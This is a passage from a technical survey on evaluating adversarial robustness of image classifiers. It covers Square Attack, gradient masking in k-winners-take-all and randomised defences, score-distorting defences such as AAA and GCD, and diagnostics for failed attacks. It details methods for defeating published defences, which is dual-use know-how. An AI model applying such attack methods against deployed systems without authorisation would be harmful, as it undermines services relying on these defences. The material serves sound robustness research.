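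Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on how often such errors occur when a defence adds random noise to each incoming image:

$$P(\text{wrong comparison})\le\frac{2L\nu\sqrt d}{|h|}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the size of the noise, $d$ the number of pixel values, $L$ the fastest rate at which the margin can change, and $|h|$ the true change in the margin from the new square. Because this is an upper limit, it doesn't prove that errors are common, but it suggests that small improvements are most at risk. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues found that Square Attack generally failed more often with smaller squares when the noise was held constant. The attack normally shrinks its squares during a run, so the comparisons probably become less reliable on the images that take longest to break.

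### AutoAttack's results on randomised defences

Croce and Hein tested randomised defences separately from the 49 deterministic networks. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the randomised defences that have a Square Attack result. En<sub>5</sub>RN is an ensemble with injected noise. The JEM models are classifiers that also model the images themselves, and the number in each name is how many random refinement steps the model applies to an image before classifying it.

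| Defence and limit | Before attack | APGD-CE | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En<sub>5</sub>RN, 8/255 | 82.39% | 48.81% | 78.61% | 45.56% | 51.48% |
| JEM-10, 8/255 | 90.99% | 11.69% | 79.32% | 9.92% | 47.6% |
| JEM-1, 8/255 | 92.31% | 9.15% | 79.25% | 8.15% | 41.8% |
| JEM-0, 8/255 | 92.82% | 7.19% | 73.12% | 6.36% | 19.8% |
| JEM-10, 4/255 | 91.03% | 49.10% | 89.32% | 47.97% | 72.6% |
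| JEM-1, 4/255 | 92.34% | 46.08% | 90.17% | 45.49% | 67.1% |
| JEM-0, 4/255 | 92.82% | 42.98% | 89.52% | 42.55% | 50.8% |

Square Attack alone would not have exposed any of the overestimates in the table. The published accuracies were between 6 and 38 points too high, but accuracy under Square Attack was even higher in every case. For JEM-10 at 8/255, the published accuracy was 47.6%. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 9.92%, while Square Attack reduced it only to 79.32%.

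The noise does not explain all of these results. Only the En<sub>5</sub>RN result comes from an attack adapted to noise, a shorter version of Square Attack that averages 20 forward passes at each step. Because JEM-0's random component has little influence, Croce and Hein attacked it without averaging, using five restarts. The 73.12% on JEM-0 is therefore poor evidence about noise, and Square Attack must have failed there mostly for another reason, which is not clear from the results. They then reused the same altered images on JEM-1 and JEM-10, so the figures for those models measure how well the images transfer.

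On En<sub>5</sub>RN, the averaged attack lowered accuracy only from 82.39% to 78.61%, which is 33 points higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack. On most deterministic CIFAR-10 networks in the same study, the gap to AutoAttack was 6 to 14 points. The shorter run may explain part of the difference.

Croce and Hein also tested two versions of a defence by Yang and colleagues whose published figures were 26.5 and 22.6 points too high. They ran only the gradient attacks, on only 1,000 images, because the defence takes so much computation.

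### A front end that hides the gradient

All the JEM models had usable gradients, so a good gradient attack measured their robustness correctly even though Square Attack overestimated it. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built networks on which standard versions of both gradient attacks and Square Attack fail.

They placed a small denoising network, which they call a front end, before an ordinary classifier and trained only the front end, using adversarial examples. They trained it with a tiny learning rate, around $10^{-6}$, for at most one epoch, whereas normal adversarial training takes dozens. The front end changed the picture very little, and the classifier kept its accuracy on unaltered images, but PGD almost stopped working against the combined model.

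This is unusual because nothing in the front end looks like a source of masking. It is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which designers normally add to help gradients flow. Boytsov and colleagues found no infinite or undefined gradients, and only 10% to 30% were close to zero. An evaluator who checked for vanishing gradients would probably have found nothing wrong.

They also built randomised ensembles of three networks, with or without front ends. The ensemble picks one of the three at random for each query or gradient computation. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 99% margins of error of at most six points. The bypass attack is PGD with gradients computed as if the front end were absent.

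| Model | Before attack | PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | Square Attack | Bypass attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | not run |
| One network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The check worked best in the second row, where accuracy was 88% under PGD but 1% under Square Attack. The third row shows that randomness alone can make Square Attack fail on networks with no robustness. PGD still worked there because the three networks share an architecture and one perturbation could fool all of them.

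The last row combines the two obstacles. Square Attack's robust accuracy estimate was 15 points below PGD's, which was still a warning sign, but it was about 71 points too high. An evaluator who reported the lower figure would have called a nearly defenceless model highly robust. Even AutoAttack's gradient attacks with averaging, followed by Square Attack, left 70% accuracy. The best ensemble of this kind kept 74%, compared with 71.1% for the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at the time.

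On ImageNet, at 4/255, Square Attack was less effective even against single networks. It left 21% on a vision transformer with a front end and 18% on the same transformer without one, so the front end was hardly responsible. (The bypass attack reduced the first figure to 0%.)

The warning almost disappeared when Boytsov and colleagues used classifiers that had already been adversarially trained. Results in the next table are cumulative across attacks, except for the transfer attack in the last column, which uses adversarial examples computed without the front end. The perturbation limit is always 8/255.

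| Training limit | Model | After gradient attacks | After Square Attack too | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | single | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 2/255 | random ensemble | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | single | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| 4/255 | random ensemble | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | single | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| 8/255 | random ensemble | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

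On the single networks, Square Attack exposed the error but left accuracy 17 to 26 points higher than under the transfer attack. On the first ensemble, it broke only eight of the 462 images that the gradient attacks had missed, and because the outputs were random, some of the eight could be chance misclassifications. Measured accuracy fell by 1.6 points to 90.8%, which was still more than 72 points too high.

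Boytsov and colleagues describe averaging for their gradient attacks but not for Square Attack, so a better-adapted Square Attack might have succeeded more often. When the AutoAttack software detects random outputs, it prints an easily missed warning that recommends its version for randomised models. That version contains only gradient attacks, so an evaluator who follows the advice loses the gradient-free check.

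Randomness can also enter by accident. Many networks contain dropout, which switches off random units during training. If an evaluator leaves a PyTorch model in training mode, dropout stays active and the model behaves much like a random ensemble. Querying the model twice with the same picture before the attack would reveal the mistake.

### Defences designed against score-based attacks

Some defences are designed to disrupt attacks like Square Attack, usually to protect a web service whose attackers cannot see the model's weights. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that even slight noise on each input neutralises most such attacks, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Disrupting these attacks can be a sensible goal for a service, but it differs from robustness against every change within the limit.

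The gap between measured and true robustness is clearest when a defence changes a network's scores but never its top class. Every adversarial example for the original network still fools the defended one, so true robust accuracy is unchanged. Any rise in accuracy under Square Attack therefore overstates robustness.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed such a defence, known as AAA. It divides the range of margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and, in its linear version, reverses the trend within each one. With their usual settings, $\tau=6$ and full reversal, a true margin $m$ between 0 and 6 appears as $6-m$. If a series of squares lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 to 1, the attacker sees it rise from 1 to 2 to 5. From a true margin of 5, Square Attack would accept a square that raises the true margin to 5.5, and could make real progress only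 if a single square took it below zero.

AAA left a normally trained WideResNet-28 with 80.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 2,500 queries of Square Attack at 8/255, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues state that AAA, their method, does not improve worst-case robustness, but a reader who took 80.59% for a robust accuracy would rank the less robust network first.

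PGD works as usual if the evaluator computes the gradient from the original scores, so it can expose the problem. If the evaluator differentiates through the altered scores instead, the gradient within each interval also points the wrong way, so PGD and Square Attack could both fail and their results could appear to agree.

An attacker who suspects that a defense reverses the trend in the observed margin can try to raise that margin instead of lowering it. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, alternated between the two, changing direction whenever progress stalled. This reduced ImageNet accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% on a model defended by AAA's sine version, which was designed to withstand adaptive attacks.

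Fu and colleagues then proposed a defence against searches for either lower or higher margins. It also works in intervals, but within each one the reported margin jumps between a rising and a falling line. With their illustrative settings, true margins of 3.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2 are reported as 1.32, 4.36, 1.80 and 3.24, so neither search can follow the steady fall in the true margin. The defence keeps the predicted class, so it does not move the decision boundary.

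*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods and introduces another, the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD). GCD searches for probabilities close to the true ones whose implied gradient points as far as possible from the real gradient, while keeping the top class the same. The table shows how often $l_\infty$ Square Attack succeeded against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at a limit of 0.05, with 1,000 queries per image.

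| Defence | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.38% | 112 |
| noise on the input | 80.52% | 179 |
| noise on the logits | 64.09% | 114 |
| random scaling of the logits | 47.31% | 91 |
| AAA, sine version | 43.41% | 82 |
| GCD | 30.71% | 11 |

The last column suggests a way to recognise a blocked search. Against GCD, successful attacks took 11 queries on average, so most of them probably ended with the initial stripes or the first few large squares, and the attack achieved very little after that. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, the successes should be spread over a longer run. An evaluator who sees a few quick successes and then none should check whether the scores are blocking the search before trusting the remaining accuracy.

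Javeri and colleagues attribute GCD's effect to the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the scores. They prove that, for very small random steps, the chance of a wrong comparison is at least that angle divided by 180 degrees. In their measurements the angle averaged 25 to 28 degrees during an attack, which puts this lower bound at only about 15%. Errors at that rate alone would hardly stop a search, so the distortion over Square Attack's much larger steps probably matters more than the local angle.

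### Rounded and saturated scores

A service that rounds its scores can block the search even if the rounding isn't meant as a defense. Suppose the service returns probabilities to two decimal places and the true margin is 0.874. A square that lowers the margin to 0.871 leaves the displayed value at 0.87, and Square Attack discards it because it accepts only a lower value. It then tries the next square on the same image, so these small gains never add up. To be accepted, a single square would have to bring the margin below 0.865, a drop three times as large.

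Random scaling of the logits can also saturate the probabilities, which blocks the search just as a large constant scale does. The version Javeri and colleagues tested multiplies the logits by a random number between 0.5 and 10 at each query, so a gap of 3 between the top two logits can become 30. They suspect this saturation is why the gradient sometimes almost vanished under that defence.

Random scaling can disrupt Square Attack even without saturation. A constant scale doesn't affect the attack, but a random scale changes between queries. Suppose adding a square lowers the logit gap from 3.0 to 2.7. If the defence draws a new scale for each image, the image with the square has the smaller scaled gap only about 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

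An evaluator with the model's weights can avoid most of these problems by reading the logits before any rounding, scaling or conversion to probabilities, but someone who can only query a finished service cannot.

### How far averaging repairs the check

An attacker facing noisy scores would naturally query each image several times and compare the averages. Qin and colleagues tested this against noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each pixel value, limiting the perturbation to 0.05. They allowed every version of Square Attack at most 10,000 queries per image, so the version that averaged over ten queries could take at most a tenth as many steps.

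| Queries averaged | Failure rate, CIFAR-10 | Failure rate, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 12.1% | 17.1% |

Averaging more than halved the failure rate on both datasets without a larger query budget. Qin and colleagues still emphasise that its benefits are limited, partly because of a theorem in which some error remains however many queries the attacker averages. That theorem covers attacks that estimate a gradient, and it gives only an upper limit on their error. The measurements are more informative for Square Attack, and they show that averaging substantially reduces its failures but does not eliminate them.

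The repair was less complete on robust networks, the ones evaluators most want to test. Qin and colleagues added stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They tuned the square size, averaged up to ten queries, and used the settings that worked best. Square Attack's failure rate still rose from 49.9% to 73.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only two points, so the noise seldom changed the predicted class. Most of the increase in failures is therefore more likely due to a weaker search, though some might be real robustness.

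The number of queries needed rises steeply as the improvements shrink, because halving the noise in an average takes four times as many queries. In the invented example above, averaging 20 queries per picture lowers the chance of a wrong comparison from 36% to about 6%. If the square lowers the margin by 0.005 instead of 0.05, the same reliability takes 2,000 queries per picture, so a run of 5,000 steps would take 10 million forward passes for one image.

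Diffusion-based purification takes an especially large amount of computation to test. It adds random noise to the picture and then removes the noise with a generative model, usually over many steps, before an ordinary network classifies the result. Two queries on the same picture therefore return different scores. AutoAttack's adapted version of Square Attack uses 1,000 attack steps and averages 20 passes at each one, so with 100 denoising steps per pass it would run the generative model up to two million times per image. An evaluator who reduces the number of images, attack steps or averaged passes to save computation also makes the check less sensitive.

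Averaging can take much less computation when the evaluator knows the source of the randomness. For an ensemble that picks one of three networks at random, running each network once gives the exact average. This would remove the randomness that helped defeat Square Attack on the ensembles of Boytsov and colleagues. Their results on single networks suggest that the attack would then work well on ordinary classifiers but would still leave measured accuracy many points too high on adversarially trained ones.

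Averaging repeated queries doesn't help if the scores are wrong in the same way every time. Javeri and colleagues make this point about their own defence, and their results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet support it. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% of images protected by GCD, but on only 24.04% when it averaged ten queries, presumably because it used up its query budget on identical answers. Against AAA, averaging lowered the success rate from 26.74% to 21.94%, but reversing direction raised it to 40.53%.

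A larger query budget has similar limits. It can help when noise only slows the search, but under AAA's linear version, extra queries mostly give the attack more chances to accept bad squares. Before starting a longer run, the evaluator should query the same image repeatedly to see whether the scores vary, and compare the returned scores with the network's original logits to see whether something has changed them. The next attack to design then depends on the defence.

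## What evaluators do when the two attacks disagree

When Square Attack breaks images that a gradient attack missed, the evaluator knows that the gradient attack's robust accuracy figure is too high, but not why or by how much. Square Attack's figure may also be far too high. Evaluators usually look for the fault in the gradient attack, repair it, and keep attacking until robust accuracy stops falling. The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) defence is a good example because several groups have attacked it and its evaluation led to a permanent check in AutoAttack.

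### Why k-winners-take-all breaks the gradient

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) tried to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced a network's ReLU activations with a function that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero, where $k$ is a fixed share of the layer's outputs. At a share of 0.1, a layer with 10,000 outputs keeps 1,000.

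Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer produces the outputs 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00, and the activation keeps the two largest and sets the other to zero. The next layer multiplies the three results by 0.5, 3 and −3 and adds them, which gives $0.5\times2.00+3\times1.01=4.03$. A tiny change to the image then raises the third output to 1.02, so the activation keeps it instead of the second, and the sum drops to $0.5\times2.00-3\times1.02=-2.06$. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this drop, because the derivative through the zeroed third output was zero. A ReLU also switches outputs on and off, but each output rises gradually from zero, so the sum never jumps.

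Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a randomly initialised layer, a smaller change to the input is enough to alter the set of winners as the layer gets wider. The network still trains normally because a weight update changes the winners for only a few training images, and the resulting jumps in the loss largely disappear when it is summed over all images.

They also knew that a black-box attack often beats a white-box one when gradients are masked, and they reported no sign of this. But their black-box tests were transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples computed on another network. These left an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 73.4% accuracy, compared with 51.4% under PGD. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls this test weak because the attack did not adapt to the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds that even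 the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

### From 52.4% to 7.40%

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on a k-WTA network, and a follow-up study added restarts.

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published figure | 52.4% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.44% |
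| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40% |

(Xiao and colleagues' lowest figures for their two adversarially trained k-WTA ResNet-18s were 50.7% and 47.4%, so the 52.4% probably belongs to another of the architectures they tested.)

In Croce and Hein's comparison, targeted APGD-DLR corrected the gradient result on most of the networks that produced a warning, but here it left accuracy 12 points higher than Square Attack did. The large effect of restarts suggests that adversarial examples were plentiful but scattered, so finding one depended partly on luck.

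Tramèr and colleagues investigated why gradient attacks failed. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated widely without a reliable trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction from an unaltered image. The margin stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, all within a 0.1% change to the input, so a gradient describes only the flat stretch where it is computed.

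Their adaptive attack therefore estimates the slope over a much larger region. It draws random perturbations $\delta_j$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8/255, the full perturbation limit, and compares the loss on opposite sides of the image. In its finite-difference form, with $M$ evaluations, the estimate is

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big].$$

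Each finite difference includes the jumps between its two points, which the ordinary gradient leaves out. The paper's formula averages gradients at the shifted images, but the text around it describes finite differences. With 20,000 evaluations per step and 100 steps, the attack reduced the robust accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%.

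That takes 2 million evaluations per image, while 30 runs of Square Attack at 5,000 queries take at most 150,000. The two results may also come from different networks, so the gap between 7.40% and 0.16% does not measure how much stronger the adaptive attack is.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that k-WTA makes adversarial training worse. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds damaging examples, and k-WTA had disabled the attack used in training.

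### The flag in AutoAttack and RobustBench

The k-WTA result prompted Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), to add a warning to AutoAttack. The software prints it when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% compared with the ensemble's gradient-based attacks. If the 0.2% is in percentage points, the threshold is 20 images on a test set of 10,000.

RobustBench marks the flagged model on its leaderboard. Its maintainers run their own adaptive attacks and encourage other researchers to submit theirs. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy from any evaluation. When Croce and colleagues wrote their paper, the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations, and the k-WTA network was the only flagged entry.

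AutoAttack's flag goes up only when Square Attack breaks images that survived all the gradient-based attacks, so it catches fewer faults than comparing Square Attack with PGD does. On Pang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network, Square Attack left far lower accuracy than APGD-CE, but targeted APGD-DLR left 0%. Square Attack would have had no images left to break, and the flag would have stayed off. The flag suits a leaderboard that publishes the AutoAttack figure, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a paper's PGD figure was sound.

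RobustBench's entry rules also keep the number of flags low, because they exclude classifiers that have generally zero gradients, give random outputs, or run an optimisation loop while classifying. AutoAttack has separate warnings for models that break these rules.

AutoAttack still seems to include the automatic checks. A 2026 copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still lists them as added in September 2021. According to the project's Ecosyste.ms record, the developers have not archived it, though they last changed the code in May 2024. Neither record shows how actively RobustBench's maintainers still follow up on flags.

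### Repairing the gradient attack

A sensible order is to start with repairs that take little work and design a new attack last. How far accuracy falls after each repair helps identify the fault. Most of the examples below come from *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), which re-evaluated published defences on 100 images each.

| Repair | Likely fault if accuracy falls sharply | Example |
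|---|---|---|
| Better step size, more iterations | unfinished search | ensemble by Pang and colleagues, 10 to 100 steps: 48% to 0% |
| Loss on logits, or a targeted loss | saturated probabilities or a poor objective | defensive distillation: 95% to 1% |
| More restarts | local maxima that trap the search | logit squeezing on MNIST: 39.0% to 5.0% |
| Approximate gradient through a non-differentiable part | missing or useless derivatives | JPEG compression, with a stronger loss as well: 74% to 1% |
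| Adaptive attack | a mechanism that general attacks do not handle | k-WTA ResNet-18: 50.0% to 0.16% |

The evaluator should first check which image PGD returns. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used libraries, including Torchattacks, returned the last image of a run even if an earlier one had fooled the network. This error could produce a warning even when the network's gradients are good.

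Square Attack's adversarial examples also help show whether PGD's search or its loss is at fault. The evaluator can compare PGD's loss on one of these examples with its loss on PGD's final image. If the loss is higher on Square Attack's example, PGD failed to find a better point, and more steps or restarts may help. If it is lower, PGD was maximising the wrong loss. Suppose that, for PGD's final image, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 and three wrong classes 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The network still classifies the image correctly, and the cross-entropy is $-\ln0.30\approx1.20$. An image with 0.45 for the correct class and 0.50 for a wrong one is misclassified, but its cross-entropy is only 0.80. A targeted or margin loss would rank the second image higher.

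Changing the loss can also weaken an attack. On a defence that can reject suspicious images, Pintor and colleagues measured 2% robust accuracy under APGD-CE and 20% under APGD-DLR. The network's scores were often nearly equal, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small. It is therefore safer to run the attack with each loss and count an image as broken if either run succeeds.

For a non-differentiable component, the standard method is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues used it against thermometer encoding. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compared three substitutes using a 50-step APGD-CE attack. Against thermometer encoding, passing the gradient through unchanged left 18.5% accuracy, while a small trained network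 left 3.7%. Against a defence with JPEG compression, the unchanged gradient did better, leaving 9.6% compared with 14.9%. A poor substitute can therefore make it look as though the component was not the problem.

BPDA is hard to apply to k-WTA because the discontinuity occurs in every layer. Xiao and colleagues argued that the errors of any smooth substitute would accumulate from layer to layer, and Tramèr and colleagues left the search for one as an exercise. Averaging over a region needs no substitute. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 random points, used more iterations and returned the best image found, which lowered accuracy on a k-WTA network from 67% to 9%.

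An evaluator who knows that a defence has a non-differentiable or random component should deal with it first. Pintor and colleagues recommend testing for missing and unstable gradients on a few images before the full attack, because extra steps don't help when the gradient is zero.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and found that simpler adaptive attacks worked better. They recommend attacking the whole defence where possible, concentrating on the parts that matter, and choosing a loss whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. One of the 13 defences adds noise to an image and rejects it if the scores change too much. Its designers had averaged PGD over the noise, but the attack failed because its loss led to images with abnormally high confidence, which the defence detected. Tramèr and colleagues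 instead altered images to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

### Diagnostics that do not need Square Attack

Pintor and colleagues turned the common faults into six indicators, which they calculate mostly from the gradient attack itself:

- the gradient is zero or its computation fails;
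- the loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image;
- the attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image;
- the best loss was still improving by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten iterations;
- the altered image fools a substitute model but not the real one;
- the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

The second test takes about 1,000 forward passes for ten images, a fifth of the query budget that AutoAttack gives Square Attack for one image. On the original k-WTA evaluation, it was positive for all ten images. The third indicator was positive for 23% of the images in the full attack and the fourth for 11%, so faulty code and too few iterations had added to the discontinuity problem. None of the indicators was positive for PGD on an undefended network or an ordinary adversarially trained one.

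Pintor and colleagues argue that their indicators find the same problems as the RobustBench flag without a computationally demanding black-box attack, and that the flag can miss flawed evaluations because black-box attacks also fail. Unlike the flag, their indicators identify the fault. But only an adversarial example proves that the measured robust accuracy is too high.

The last indicator may also raise false alarms. It flagged all six recent robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested, including Carmon and colleagues' model, which has lost little robust accuracy under later attacks. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran PGD without a perturbation limit on Carmon and colleagues' model and reduced its accuracy to 0%. The indicator's result therefore seems to depend on how the evaluator runs the unlimited attack.

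Gomes measured how much a network masks its gradients, not just whether it does. One of the two best measures is the cosine similarity between the perturbation from a one-step attack and the perturbation from ten steps of PGD. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, so a low value means that the first gradient was a poor guide to the direction PGD ended up taking. The other measures how much PGD changes direction between steps. The table shows the first measure beside accuracy under three attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

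| Network | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.0% | 65.0% | 57.0% | 0.68 |
| Feature scattering | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Gradient clipping | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Undefended WideResNet-28 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |

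SPSA gave almost no sign that PGD had overestimated the robust accuracy of feature scattering and adversarial interpolation by about 29 and 35 points. Its half-point advantage over PGD is too small to be meaningful, because the rounding of the results suggests samples of only 100 to 200 images. In Croce and Hein's comparison, Square Attack left robust accuracy about five points lower than APGD-CE did on the same two defences. The cosine similarity clearly distinguished them from the other published robust networks, and it needs only about 22 passes per image. SPSA, with 256 samples and 15 steps, needs about 7,700 if each sample takes two queries.

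But the undefended network has the lowest similarity in the table, and PGD breaks it easily. Low similarity is suspicious only when the network also appears robust, and Gomes notes that an evaluator first needs a reference value from a robust network of the same architecture. The evidence is also partly circular. Gomes judged the measures by how well they matched the gap between one-step accuracy and accuracy under stronger attacks, and a comparison of one-step and ten-step perturbations is likely to match that gap. The preprint still contains some drafting notes, and it gives no running times to support its claim of needing less computation.

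### Automated search for adaptive attacks

Yao and colleagues automated much of the trial and error in designing an attack. Their program, Adaptive AutoAttack (A3), first looks for layers that it can remove or replace with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter of the combinations, doubles the number of images and repeats. When one attack remains, A3 searches for another that works on the images that are still classified correctly, building a sequence of up to three attacks. The pool includes PGD, APGD, Square Attack and NES, which estimates a gradient from the model's scores.

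On ten of 24 defences, A3 lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On five leading adversarially trained networks, the difference was less than 0.1 points, and A3's search alone took nine to 13 hours per network on one graphics card. The search is therefore a poor use of computation for an ordinary adversarially trained network that shows no warning signs.

On the k-WTA defence, A3 came close to matching an expert's attack. Yao and colleagues removed NES from the pool of attacks, because researchers already knew that it worked, and had A3 search for a different one. At 8/255, A3 reduced robust accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 5.40% under AutoAttack and 0.16% under the expert attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The search took almost 14 hours.

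A3 can also stop too early. On an adversarially trained k-WTA network at the smaller limit of 4/255, accuracy was 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% under A3. An evaluator could easily have taken this agreement as confirmation that the estimate was right. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image, A3 reduced accuracy to 17.70% after about 64 hours of searching and attacking.

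Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because every defence needs its own adjustments. Yao and colleagues agree that experts must still invent new kinds of attack, but their results show that a program can often find a good combination of existing ones. The program sometimes does better than a specialist. On a defence that detects suspicious images, A3 with a sequence of eight attacks reduced robust accuracy to 26.87%, compared with 31.6% under the designers' own adaptive attack combined with black-box attacks.

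More recent methods improve individual repairs. The PGD variant in *Stop Walking in Circles!* (2025) stops early, which could leave more computation for restarts. Wang's 2026 evaluation of a discontinuous final stage adds attacks on the original network, which has ordinary gradients. That approach does not carry over to k-WTA, because the k-WTA activation is part of every layer and removing it does not leave a usable network. The nearest equivalent may be a k-WTA network that keeps more of its outputs and so has smaller jumps. Tramèr and colleagues suggest testing whether adversarial examples from such a network transfer to the original k-WTA network, but they did not run the experiment.
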